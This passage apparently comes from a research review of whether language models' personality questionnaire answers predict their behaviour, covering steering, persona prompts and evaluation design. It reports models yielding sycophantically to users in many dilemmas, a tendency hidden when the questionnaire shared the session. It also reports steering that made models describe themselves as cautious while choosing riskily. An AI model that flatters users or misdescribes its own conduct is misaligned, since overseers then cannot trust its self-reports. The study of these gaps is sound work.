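- Boldness: is original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity: adds preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

The final questionnaire has 100 items and is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for each of the five groups of items, and the same groups appeared when Contreras analyzed the two halves of the data separately.

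Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the models to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them for the same five qualities. The models' self-reports correlated with these ratings at .09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Three language models also rated the replies, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at .51, so the models that wrote the replies differed in ways that observers could see.

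The mismatch between self-reports and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness. People's ratings were more reliable for this quality than for any other, yet they correlated with self-reports at −.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below the average for all models, but people rated it almost two SDs above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was about two SDs below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

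Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40 between self-reports and human ratings. The ratings had a reliability of only .31, so even a perfect self-report couldn't be expected to correlate with them above √.31 (about .56). The observed correlation is 71% of that maximum, but its confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was also nearly unrelated to how many words the models wrote (r = .12).

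For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the language models' ratings but at .18 with people's ratings. The difference is barely significant (*p* = .04), without a correction for the number of comparisons. A researcher who validates a questionnaire against a language model's ratings could therefore get a better result than one who uses human ratings.

These results are evidence against the idea that borrowed human vocabulary is the main problem, but weaker evidence against the idea that the items are too broad. "I tend to add disclaimers" describes something models do, but it still describes a general tendency rather than the next reply. However, a general tendency should predict a rating of many replies better than it predicts a single choice, so a correlation of .09 is low even by the standard of .20.

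Contreras compared different models without inducing traits in any of them, so the study can't show whether an induction that raised a model's guardedness score would also make it more cautious. The questionnaire's format may also partly explain the low correlations. Some of the 300 items described a situation with four possible reactions instead of asking for a rating. Models that scored high on a quality in one format didn't tend to score high on it in the other (correlation −.07). If two kinds of self-report about the same quality disagree this much, neither would probably predict behavior well.

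### What stays in the conversation

In a same-session design, the model's ratings are still in its context when it makes its choices. If it has just given a 7 to an item about sticking to its own judgment and a user then disagrees with it, the most natural continuation is a reply that doesn't give in. Priming by the earlier answer can produce this consistency without any lasting disposition, and the effect should disappear in a new conversation.

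*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested this by repeating the experiment in separate sessions with the same settings. The last two columns compare each measure with itself across the two designs.

| Task | Self-report and behavior, same session | Self-report and behavior, separate sessions | Self-report across designs | Behavior across designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
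| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The correlation between self-reports and behavior disappeared for sycophancy. The models described themselves in much the same way in both designs, so the change was in their behavior. They almost never gave in to the user when the questionnaire about independent judgment was in context, but they gave in on 43% of the dilemmas when the questionnaire about deferring was in context and on 55% when there was no questionnaire. Someone who tested these models only in the same session as the questionnaire about independent judgment would have concluded that they weren't sycophantic.

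Even the BFI, which doesn't mention disagreements or cards, changed the models' choices. With it in the conversation, they gave in on 17% of the dilemmas instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. So a questionnaire check in the same session can change the behavior the experimenter wants to explain. Hauser and colleagues raise the same objection to asking people to rate their anger.

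The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the answers. A researcher could separate them by replacing the model's ratings with the opposite ones before the task starts. If the model then acted in line with the false ratings, the answers would be causing the effect. If it acted as before, reading the questions would be enough to cause it.

For honesty, the correlation between self-reports and behavior mostly held when the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions. The researchers suggest that attitudes to confidence and actual changes in confidence both come from something stable in the model that doesn't depend on the conversation. This is plausible, since how sure a model is of a fact should depend more on its training than on an earlier questionnaire. But the average correlation of .53 comes mostly from a few models. It was at least .86 in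 Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, and no higher than .15 in seven others. Over all four tasks, only Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions.

### Characters that steadied only the self-reports

Perhaps the agreement disappeared because the two sessions shared only a few technical settings. The researchers therefore gave the models 30 characters from a public collection, such as a former Olympic discus thrower, a youth pastor who plays video games and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. They put the same description before the questionnaire in one session and before the task in another.

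The characters made self-reports steadier. The correlation between scores from the same-session and separate-session designs rose from .53 to .67 for intention and from .01 to .61 for openness. But the characters didn't restore agreement between self-report and behavior in any of the nine models that lacked it in separate sessions. In the two models that had kept it, the correlation fell from .65 to .40 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and from .66 to .50 (Llama 3.3 70B). For sycophancy, the average correlation rose only from −.07 to .09.

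This result shows that steady answers to a questionnaire don't guarantee matching behavior. It is weaker evidence about trait inductions, because most of the characters are defined by a job, a hobby or a nationality. Describing a character as a bus driver who dislikes gossip doesn't imply that the character would turn over more cards or give in to a user. Prompts that describe a trait with a list of adjectives, like those of Serapio-García and colleagues, would have been a fairer test.

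Context also can't fully explain the failures in earlier experiments, because a personality prompt is in the input of both sessions. In ActTraitBench, collecting self-reports and choices in one session narrowed the gap between them but didn't close it.

### Different causes inside the model

In any experiment with prompts, the same prompt may affect the model's internal state differently in a questionnaire and in a game, because the two are different texts. Steering partly avoids this problem, since the researcher can add the same direction to the model's activations, at the same strength, during both.

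In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They measured behavior with the card game and a balloon game, in which each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. In both games, the model states in advance how far it will go. For self-report, the researchers used the BFI-44, scored for the combination of traits that risk-takers tend to have, and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about 30 risky activities.

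They built the directions from several kinds of material:

- Trait descriptions. Some described people who take risks, such as someone who goes skydiving without hesitation. Others were Big Five profiles that never mention risk, such as "imaginative, curious" and "outgoing, energetic".
- The model's own choices. The researchers gave the model 32 versions of the card game, with different odds and stakes, and ranked them by how many cards it tended to turn over. They then subtracted its average activations in the low half from those in the high half.
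- Task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible".

Adding any direction to a model's activations, even a random one, can disturb its answers. The researchers therefore also steered each model with random directions, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. Each case in the table combines one way of building a direction, one model, and one game or questionnaire.

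| Source of the direction | Moved self-report | Moved behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 31 of 40 cases | 0 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices | weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 cases |
| Task instructions | 24 of 32 cases | 11 of 16 cases |

Trait descriptions changed the models' self-reports but not their choices. Even at up to eight times the usual steering strength, the directions from these descriptions seemed to affect behavior no more, on average, than a random direction. The breadth of the descriptions doesn't explain this well, because the descriptions of risk-takers are much narrower than the Big Five profiles and were no better at changing behavior.

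The directions from the models' own choices had by far the largest effect on behavior. But they don't seem to represent a general willingness to take risks, since a direction built from one game had only 7% as much effect in the other. A model presumably turns over more cards in versions of the card game with better odds, so the direction may make a game look safer to the model, or just favor larger numbers, without changing its attitude to risk. In that case, there would be no reason for the model's self-report to change.

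Task instructions were the only source that moved both. To find out how much of this came from the wording, the researchers built directions for twelve superficial features, such as mentions of the game, large quantities and the format of the answer. They then removed these from the steering direction. If *v* is the steering direction and *q* is a direction of length 1 for one such feature, the cleaned direction is

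v − (v · q) q

where *v* · *q* measures how much of *v* points along *q*. If *v* is (0.8, 0.6) and *q* is (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 0.6). The cleaned direction can still affect the model, but no longer through that feature.

After this cleaning, task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behavior (confidence interval 18% to 47%). Most of the loss came from removing quantities. "Flip as many cards as possible" is partly an instruction to name a large number, and a large number counts as a risky choice. The directions from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect on behavior. Task instructions and trait descriptions kept about 65% of their effect on self-report.

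The 32% figure may underestimate what the instructions contributed apart from their wording. In these games, players take more risk by choosing a larger quantity, so removing the direction for quantity may also remove part of the intended strategy. But the twelve features can't cover every cue, and any cue the researchers missed would make the remaining effect look larger than it is.

Kocielnik and colleagues also found that the directions that moved behavior were nearly at right angles to those that moved self-report. Removing everything that a direction shared with the other kind left between 92% and 102% of its effect. The directions that moved self-report overlapped much more with one another. When the researchers removed what the descriptions of risk-takers shared with the other self-report directions, only 7% of the effect was left. A description of a skydiver and a list of adjectives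 about curiosity seem to change questionnaire answers in much the same way. The researchers could also move self-report and behavior in opposite ways, so that a model claimed to be cautious while making riskier choices, or the reverse.

This is the most direct evidence that self-reports and choices can have separate causes, but it covers only one trait, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and single decisions. Larger models might more reliably connect a description of a person to the choices that person would make. An agent that makes a long series of decisions might also have more opportunity to express a trait than a model that gives one number.

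Self-reported risk-taking and risky choices could also plausibly have separate causes. In a large study of people that the researchers cite, risk questionnaires agreed with one another, while behavioral tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with other tasks. A failure to change choices in the card game may partly reflect what the game measures. Agreeableness, a trait tested in earlier experiments, might have given a different result, since steering a Mistral model towards it reportedly made the model more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

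One of Berg and Lulla's feature sets raised both the SD3 score and the vignette scores, but the vignette scores also came from ratings, so they count as self-report in this comparison.

### Which results each explanation fits

Breadth explains weak effects well when the task is only loosely connected to the trait. In *The Personality Illusion*, it was not obvious how many cards a disciplined character would choose. Breadth also fits the card game in the later study, where intention items did better than the Big Five. But it can't explain why some models' self-reported guardedness was unrelated to how guarded they seemed, or why descriptions of risk-takers didn't change any choices.

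Context explains the sycophancy results best. The models chose differently when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation, while their self-reports stayed much the same. Context doesn't explain the steering results, because the two measurements were taken in separate sessions with the same steering.

Self-reports and choices can't always have separate internal causes, although the steering results fit that explanation. If trait descriptions never affected behavior, the prompts in Zakazov and colleagues' experiment wouldn't have made the kind teachers stop so early. Unlike a steering direction, a prompt keeps its words in the input, where the model can connect "kind" with a learner in pain or "cooperative" with a move called "Cooperate". The steering directions made from task instructions similarly relied on cues about quantity, and lost most of their effect on behavior without them.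 A prompt can therefore change choices through its wording even when a steering direction made from the same trait description would not.

Fine-tuning may be able to connect self-reports and choices. Kocielnik and colleagues report that *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on risky choices can lead models to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Steering with a model's own choices hardly had this effect. This may be because training on many choices changes the weights behind both self-reports and choices, whereas a steering direction taken from one game captures only what matters in that game. If so, the separation in the steering study reflects the state of those four models before any such training, not a limit on what models can learn.

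This finding is evidence that self-reports can reflect a learned behavior, which most of the experiments with prompts don't provide. But it shows that training on choices can change self-report, whereas a questionnaire check has to infer changed choices from a changed self-report. Lulla and colleagues' experiment comes closer, since training models on questionnaire answers changed their choices in dilemmas. In both cases, the training may have changed self-report and behavior separately, without giving the model one disposition that produces both. To test for a shared disposition, a researcher could fine-tune a model on risky choices in the card game, then measure its self-report and its choices in an unrelated setting, such as medical advice. If further training on cautious advice then lowered both its self-reported risk-taking and the number of cards it turned over, a shared disposition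 would be the simplest explanation.

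## What a passed or failed check permits one to conclude

Suppose a researcher prompts a model to be agreeable, and its agreeableness score rises from 3.6 to 4.8. In the Ultimatum Game, the model then accepts an offer of $2 that it used to refuse. To conclude that it accepted because it was agreeable, the researcher needs five premises:

1. The prompt raised the score.
2. The rise goes beyond repeating the description or acting it out on the questionnaire.
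3. The state behind the rise is still present when the model decides about the $2.
4. Agreeableness bears on whether to accept an unfair offer.
5. The prompt changed the decision by way of that state, not directly through its wording.

A passed questionnaire check is good evidence that the prompt raised the score and that the model understood the description. It gives little support to the rest of the argument, which needs other tests.

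### The prompt raised the score

The researcher decides which runs get the trait prompt, and the runs are otherwise alike, so a clearly higher score in the prompted runs shows that the added text raised it. It does not show which property of the text was responsible. A list of personality adjectives may also signal that a personality test is coming and make the model's answers more flattering.

A control persona can show how much of a score change comes from the trait described. It matches the real prompt in length and tone but describes something else. For "extremely kind, extremely generous, extremely cooperative", the control might be "extremely musical, extremely elegant, extremely athletic". If the real prompt raises the agreeableness score by 1.2 points and the control raises it by 0.3, from 3.6 to 3.9, only 0.9 points of the original rise come from the description of agreeableness.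 For a trait that sounds bad, the control should sound bad too, with adjectives such as "clumsy" and "forgetful".

The control persona should also play the game. If the musical control also accepts the $2, agreeableness probably has little to do with that choice. Keluskar and colleagues instead kept the trait and softened the tone. In steering experiments, random directions of equal strength serve the same purpose as control personas.

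### The rise goes beyond the description

A model that passes may only be playing a character on the questionnaire. Even if a trait in a model is only a consistently played role, people who haven't read the prompt should be able to recognize it from what the model says and does elsewhere.

Leaving trait words out of the induction makes the check harder. The prompt could instead describe a woman who lent her car to a neighbor she barely knew and stayed late to help a colleague move desks. A model can still infer that she is agreeable and answer the questionnaire accordingly, so this rules out only the crudest copying. The change is more useful for the task, because if none of the episodes involves money or bargaining, a model that accepts the $2 has had to generalize from them.

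Another way to check an induced trait is to ask observers who don't know which personality the model was given. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) set up 100 agents based on GPT-4o, each with a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. Every agent talked with 15 observers, also GPT-4o, who played its relatives, friends or colleagues in five everyday scenarios each. The observers then rated the agent on a 50-item inventory, based only on the dialogues. Sixteen people also read some of the dialogues and rated the agents. The table gives rank correlations.

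| Trait | Assigned level and self-report | Assigned level and observers | Human ratings and self-report | Human ratings and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The observers identified the assigned levels fairly well for every trait except openness, so the prompts changed how the agents talked as well as how they rated themselves. Their judgments are better evidence of an effect outside the questionnaire than any questionnaire score.

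The agents' conversation was milder than their self-reports, though. On average, observers rated them 0.91 points more agreeable than the agents rated themselves. One agent, Ethan, had the lowest possible level of agreeableness and rated himself 1.7, but his observers rated him 3.0. When a senior colleague asked him how to divide up a project's resources, Ethan was unenthusiastic, but he apologized for not being more help and went along with the colleague's suggestions.

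There are too few human ratings to settle which source is more accurate. With 16 ratings, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.79. The observers run on the same model as the agents, so they may also associate the same ways of talking with disagreeableness. The prompt told the agents to reflect their personality in their responses, so the observers were rating an instructed performance. Blind ratings can show how far a role extends but not that it is more than a role. They also cover only what an agent says in conversation, which may differ from the choices it makes.

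In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots with different personalities and had 500 people each talk with one and rate its personality. The chatbots' self-reports correlated with the users' ratings at 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.5 for the other traits. One person's impression is a noisy measure, which lowers these correlations.

The inventories agreed with one another at about 0.85. A researcher who checks a BFI result with a second inventory will therefore usually get the same answer, whether or not users would notice the trait.

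Self-reports and observers' ratings can also differ before a trait is induced. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models that had been told little more than "You are a student" rated themselves as having moderate ADHD characteristics, but observers saw only slightly elevated ADHD-like behavior. To measure how much an induction changed behavior, a researcher also needs observers' ratings of the model without the induction.

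### The state lasts until the choice

A questionnaire in a fresh conversation measures the model just after it has read the prompt, but the choice may come many turns later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested four models that simulated people with ADHD, at two levels of intensity, and tried five ways of keeping them in character. All five slowed the drift away from the persona, but none stopped it. The most effective was an instruction about the specific behavior to correct, which reduced the later rate of decline by 87%. Repeating the full persona description worked better than reminders to reflect on it.

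Most of the games and dilemmas in this literature take only one turn, so there is little time for drift. The description is certainly in the prompt when the model chooses, but it is less clear that the model has formed any lasting state from it.

Ren and colleagues looked for such a state in the activations of models that simulated users. They measured the cosine similarity between the direction in which activations shifted when the user's attitude to risk changed and the direction that separated the two options. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was between 0.04 and 0.10 before the models read the options. After they read them, it rose to between 0.64 and 0.95 for the choices between vivid and muted colors.

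This is expected, since a model can't lean towards a tangerine phone case before anyone has mentioned one. But it suggests that the models worked out what the persona implied only when a question came up. If so, a questionnaire answer and a choice are separate inferences from the same text, and they may not agree.

Giving the questionnaire in a separate session keeps the answers from influencing the choice, but the check then takes place at a different point from the choice. Branching solves both problems by copying the conversation just before the decision, then giving one copy the questionnaire and letting the other choose. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, use this method with simulated users and put each question to a separate branch.

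### The trait bears on the task

Even a perfect agreeableness score is not evidence that agreeable people accept unfair offers. Researchers usually take that premise from studies of people, where the links between traits and behavior are often weak. A model may also interpret the trait differently, as in the Milgram experiment, where the most agreeable teachers stopped first.

*Behavioral calibration* addresses this problem by selecting inductions for their effect on choices instead of on questionnaire answers. Okada, Garg and colleagues (*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, 2026) needed agents with different attitudes to risk for an experiment on how pairs reach joint decisions. They wrote eight short personas, gave each to 50 agents based on Llama-3.3-70B, and had all 400 agents play a foraging game alone for 120 rounds.

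In each round, the agent chose one of nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. A predator might attack, at a cost of 10 points, and attacks were likelier at the higher locations. The agents had to learn how much likelier from experience. The researchers then fitted a model of choice to each agent's decisions, in which the value of a location is

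(chance of safety × reward^θ) − (chance of attack × 10^θ)

The parameter θ measures attitude to risk. An agent with a θ of 1 cares only about the average payoff, and a lower θ makes it more cautious. Suppose location 5 is safe 70% of the time and location 9 is safe 30% of the time. With a θ of 1, location 5 is worth 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 10 = 14.5 and location 9 is worth 0.3 × 81 − 0.7 × 10 = 17.3, so the agent prefers location 9. With a θ of 0.33, the values are about 1.4 and −0.2, so it prefers location 5.

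| Persona, in paraphrase | Average θ | Use in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| thinks avoiding risk is wise and intends to take the safe option | 0.00 | none |
| sees risk-taking as unwise and leans toward the safer option | 0.00 | none |
| wants the highest average payoff and weighs gains and losses evenly | 0.33 | "averse" |
| takes the bolder option only when it pays off on balance | 0.57 | none |
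| weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | "neutral" |
| sees risk-taking as worthwhile and leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 | "risky" |
| thinks moderate risks are worthwhile and leans toward the bolder option | 1.43 | none |
| is confident about risk and intends to take the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 | none |

The average for 764 people who played the same game was 0.74, close to the "neutral" persona.

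The "averse" persona shows why calibration is useful. Its text describes someone indifferent to risk, which would mean a θ of 1, but agents with this text were much more cautious than people. A risk questionnaire would probably have classified these agents as neutral. The two openly cautious personas were useless because every agent that had them stayed at location 1 for all 120 rounds.

Testing an induction at several strengths, or *graded doses*, shows where choices respond to it. Okada, Garg and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between persona strength and θ for five of their eight personas. The averages for those five were 0.00, 0.00, 0.70, 1.40 and 1.46, so nearly all the change came in two steps. The correlation includes 250 agents but only five texts and one model. Middle doses deserve particular attention because *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* raises the possibility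 that models simulate partial or borderline profiles least reliably. A pass at the extremes may therefore not apply to moderate doses.

The researchers also tried personas in the style of Big Five statements, with ten agents at each of five levels. Average θ ranged only from 0.07 to 0.92, compared with 0.00 to 1.34 for the personas about risk. This fits the idea that broad traits have weaker effects on specific choices.

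Calibration doesn't show that the agents have a general attitude to risk. The "risky" persona is an instruction to lean toward the bolder option whenever a choice involves risk, which is close to an instruction for the game. Besides θ, the personas also affected the fitted learning rate, which measures how strongly an agent reacts to each attack or escape. It was 0.94 for the averse persona and 0.45 for the risky one. Researchers who select personas for their effect in one game also can't count that effect as a discovery. A better test would be to fit θ in the foraging game and use it to predict choices in a different one, such as the card game.

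More tasks also make the premise easier to test. Before running the agreeableness experiment, the researcher could list tasks in which an agreeable model should act differently, for example by accepting low offers, helping a stranger with a form or softening a harsh review. She could add others that agreeableness shouldn't affect, such as estimating how many marbles are in a jar. If the model's behavior changes across the first group but not the second, agreeableness is a good explanation. If it changes in both groups, the prompt has changed the character more generally. If it changes only when the model has to accept or refuse an offer, the trait may not be involved.

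### The trait, not the wording, changed the choice

Testing for mediation by the questionnaire score can't settle this premise when one prompt causes both the score and the choice. Here is an invented case in which a model divides $10 with a stranger:

| Prompt | Level | Generosity score | Amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a bit generous" | 1 | 3.0 | $3.00 |
| "generous" | 2 | 4.5 | $4.50 |
| "extremely generous" | 3 | 5.0 | $5.00 |

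Suppose the model has no disposition at all. It reads the word "generous" with its qualifier and picks a fitting number, once for the questionnaire and once for the money. A regression of the amount on both the level and the score gives

amount = 0 × level + 1 × score

A researcher would report that the score fully mediates the effect of the prompt, even though the score had no effect on the amount. The level, coded as 1, 2 and 3, measures the strength of the words poorly, because the step from "a bit generous" to "generous" is larger than the next one. The score measures the strength of the same words better, so the regression attributes the prompt's whole effect to the score.

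More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. The analysis can also miss a disposition that does drive the choice. If the score is 5.0 at every level, it can't account for any of the differences in giving.

The researcher has to separate the trait from the wording in the experiment itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, she could swap the names of the moves, so that "Cooperate" is the one that exploits the other player. When prompted to be cooperative, a model that matches words would choose "Cooperate", but one that is disposed to work with others would choose "Defect" based on the payoffs. The swap might confuse a weaker model, so she should first ask models that haven't been given the trait prompt to explain what each move does. She could also change the induction instead of the test, by using examples of behavior that contain no trait words.

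A researcher could also intervene inside the model. When Ren and colleagues blocked the models' access to the description of the user's attitude to risk, nearly all of its intended effect disappeared, so the prompt hadn't created a state in those models that could produce the effect without the text.

That result does not rule out trait-driven choice. A model that uses a description each time it chooses could still apply it consistently across many tasks. Personas with invented trait labels also affected choices. The experiment shows that the models depended on the text, but not that they depended on its particular words.

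Steering can change a model's activations without a prompt. But it can also change the model's choices without changing its self-reports, so the questionnaire can't confirm that the researcher has found the trait behind those choices.

### Attributes that nobody mentioned

Even if the choice didn't come directly from the wording, it may have come from another attribute that changed along with the trait. *The Illusion of Intervention* explains how this happens in experiments with simulated users. In one example, two health coaches each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man, and the first coach uses more technical language about exercise. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may make the man a serious athlete when he talks to the first coach and less active when he talks to the second.

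Suppose, with invented figures, that athletes rate any coach 3 and other people rate any coach 4. If the man is an athlete in 80% of conversations with the first coach and 30% with the second, the average ratings are

first coach: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2

second coach: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.7

The second coach seems half a point better, although neither coach affected anyone's rating. In a randomized experiment with people, both groups would have about the same share of athletes. Lin, Yun and colleagues therefore argue that experiments on simulated users are more like observational studies, in which different kinds of people end up in different conditions.

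*Negative control outcomes* can reveal the problem. These are attributes that the treatment couldn't change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. In one experiment, the simulated users read a leading statement before answering a survey question. In others, they discussed a book or film with an assistant that was either positive or negative about it. The simulated users' answers about their race, citizenship and politics often differed between conditions, though two small, older models showed very little difference in the film experiment.

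Such a difference has to be compared with what chance would produce. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition for most users. For an attribute present half the time, two groups of 30 trials will differ by about 10 percentage points on average through chance alone.

The researchers then fixed more of each user's attributes in the prompt. General details such as region, income, education and marital status sometimes widened the difference between conditions. Religion and details tied to the survey question or recommendation usually narrowed it. The estimated treatment effects changed as the first details were added and then leveled off, which suggests that the original estimates were partly due to the simulated users having become different people.

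These experiments held the persona fixed and varied what happened to it, whereas trait induction varies the persona itself. The same problem probably arises, because a model prompted to be extremely agreeable may portray someone older, more religious or less well-off, who might take the $2 for reasons other than agreeableness.

A conversation with a coach can't turn a man into an athlete, so a model that imagines this change is clearly making an error. But agreeable people may differ in age from disagreeable ones, so a model that imagines an older person when made more agreeable isn't necessarily wrong. The researcher is then comparing two kinds of people, as in a survey, and can't tell what would happen if the same person became more agreeable.

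To look for such changes, she could copy the conversation just before the decision and ask each copy about one attribute, such as age, income or religion. Unchanged answers would be only weak reassurance, because in the book experiment some models' demographic answers stayed nearly the same even though the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added details.

Fixing the attributes works better for some than for others, as the neutrality gap showed for users without a preference. When Ren and colleagues put a detailed life story in the prompt, the user's attitude to risk still shifted unrelated choices in 40.5% to 71.1% of situations. Stating a preference can also weaken the trait's effect on related choices. When they told Qwen3-32B that a user had a definite preference at one end of the unrelated attribute, such as muted colors, the user's attitude to risk had about 18% less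 effect on risky choices. Age and income should be easier to fix because they have definite values.

### How far a pass should change one's mind

The weakness of an easy check can be put in numbers. This example is illustrative, and its probabilities are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a prompt gives a model a general disposition. A model with the disposition would pass the questionnaire check with a probability of 0.95. A model without it would pass with a probability of 0.90, because it can infer the right answers from the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a disposition after a pass is

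(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 0.31

The pass has barely changed anything. Now suppose she uses a stricter check. The score has to rise by more than it does with a control persona, blind observers have to notice the trait, and answers about unrelated traits have to stay where they were. A model with the disposition still passes with a probability of 0.95, but a model without it passes only 0.30 of the time:

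(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.285 ÷ 0.495 ≈ 0.58

The disposition is now more likely than not, but far from certain. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality would raise the probability to about 0.81. Passing a second inventory wouldn't raise it that much, because a model that can infer the answers to one inventory can infer the answers to the other.

How strongly a passed check supports the conclusion that a model has a disposition depends on how often models without it also pass, and researchers rarely estimate that rate. They could estimate it by testing models they have reason to think lack the disposition. For example, they could instruct a model to answer the questionnaire as an agreeable person would but to make its later choices as itself. If such models pass as often as models with the induced trait, researchers can't use the check to distinguish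 role-playing on the questionnaire from a broader disposition.

### The four possible outcomes

| Check | Behavior | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | moved | The induction affects both self-report and choices. | Whether the trait, the wording or some other attribute changed the choices. |
| passed | did not move | A higher score isn't enough to change this choice. | Whether the trait bears on the task, and whether the experiment could have detected a modest effect. |
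| failed | moved | The induction affects choices in a way that this inventory doesn't pick up. | Whether the inventory missed the trait or something else changed the choices. |
| failed | did not move | There is no sign that the induction worked. | Whether a stronger induction or better measures would show an effect. The hypothesis about the trait remains untested. |

The second row describes the main result of *The Personality Illusion*. That result is the most informative about the check itself, because it shows that a model can pass the questionnaire without acting differently. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the trait, since even a disciplined person might not turn over fewer cards.

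A failed check doesn't show that the prompt left behavior unchanged. The score may have had no room to rise, as may have happened with Llama-3.1-8B on conscientiousness, even if the prompt made the model more careful in a task. A model may also keep giving the self-description its developers trained into it while its choices change. And the inventory may not suit the model, so that even a model with the disposition would often fail.

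A failure is much weaker evidence against a disposition if models that have the disposition often fail the check. In the illustrative example, failing the stricter check would lower the probability of a disposition from 0.30 to about 0.03. If a model with the disposition passed only half the time, a failure would lower the probability only to about 0.23.

In Bin Tareaf's simulated societies, Qwen2.5-3B failed the questionnaire check, yet its agents' behavior varied more between combinations of traits than that of Qwen2.5-32B, which passed. This comparison is possible only because Bin Tareaf published the behavior of the excluded models. Researchers who drop a model as soon as it fails the questionnaire never find out whether its behavior changed with the induced traits.
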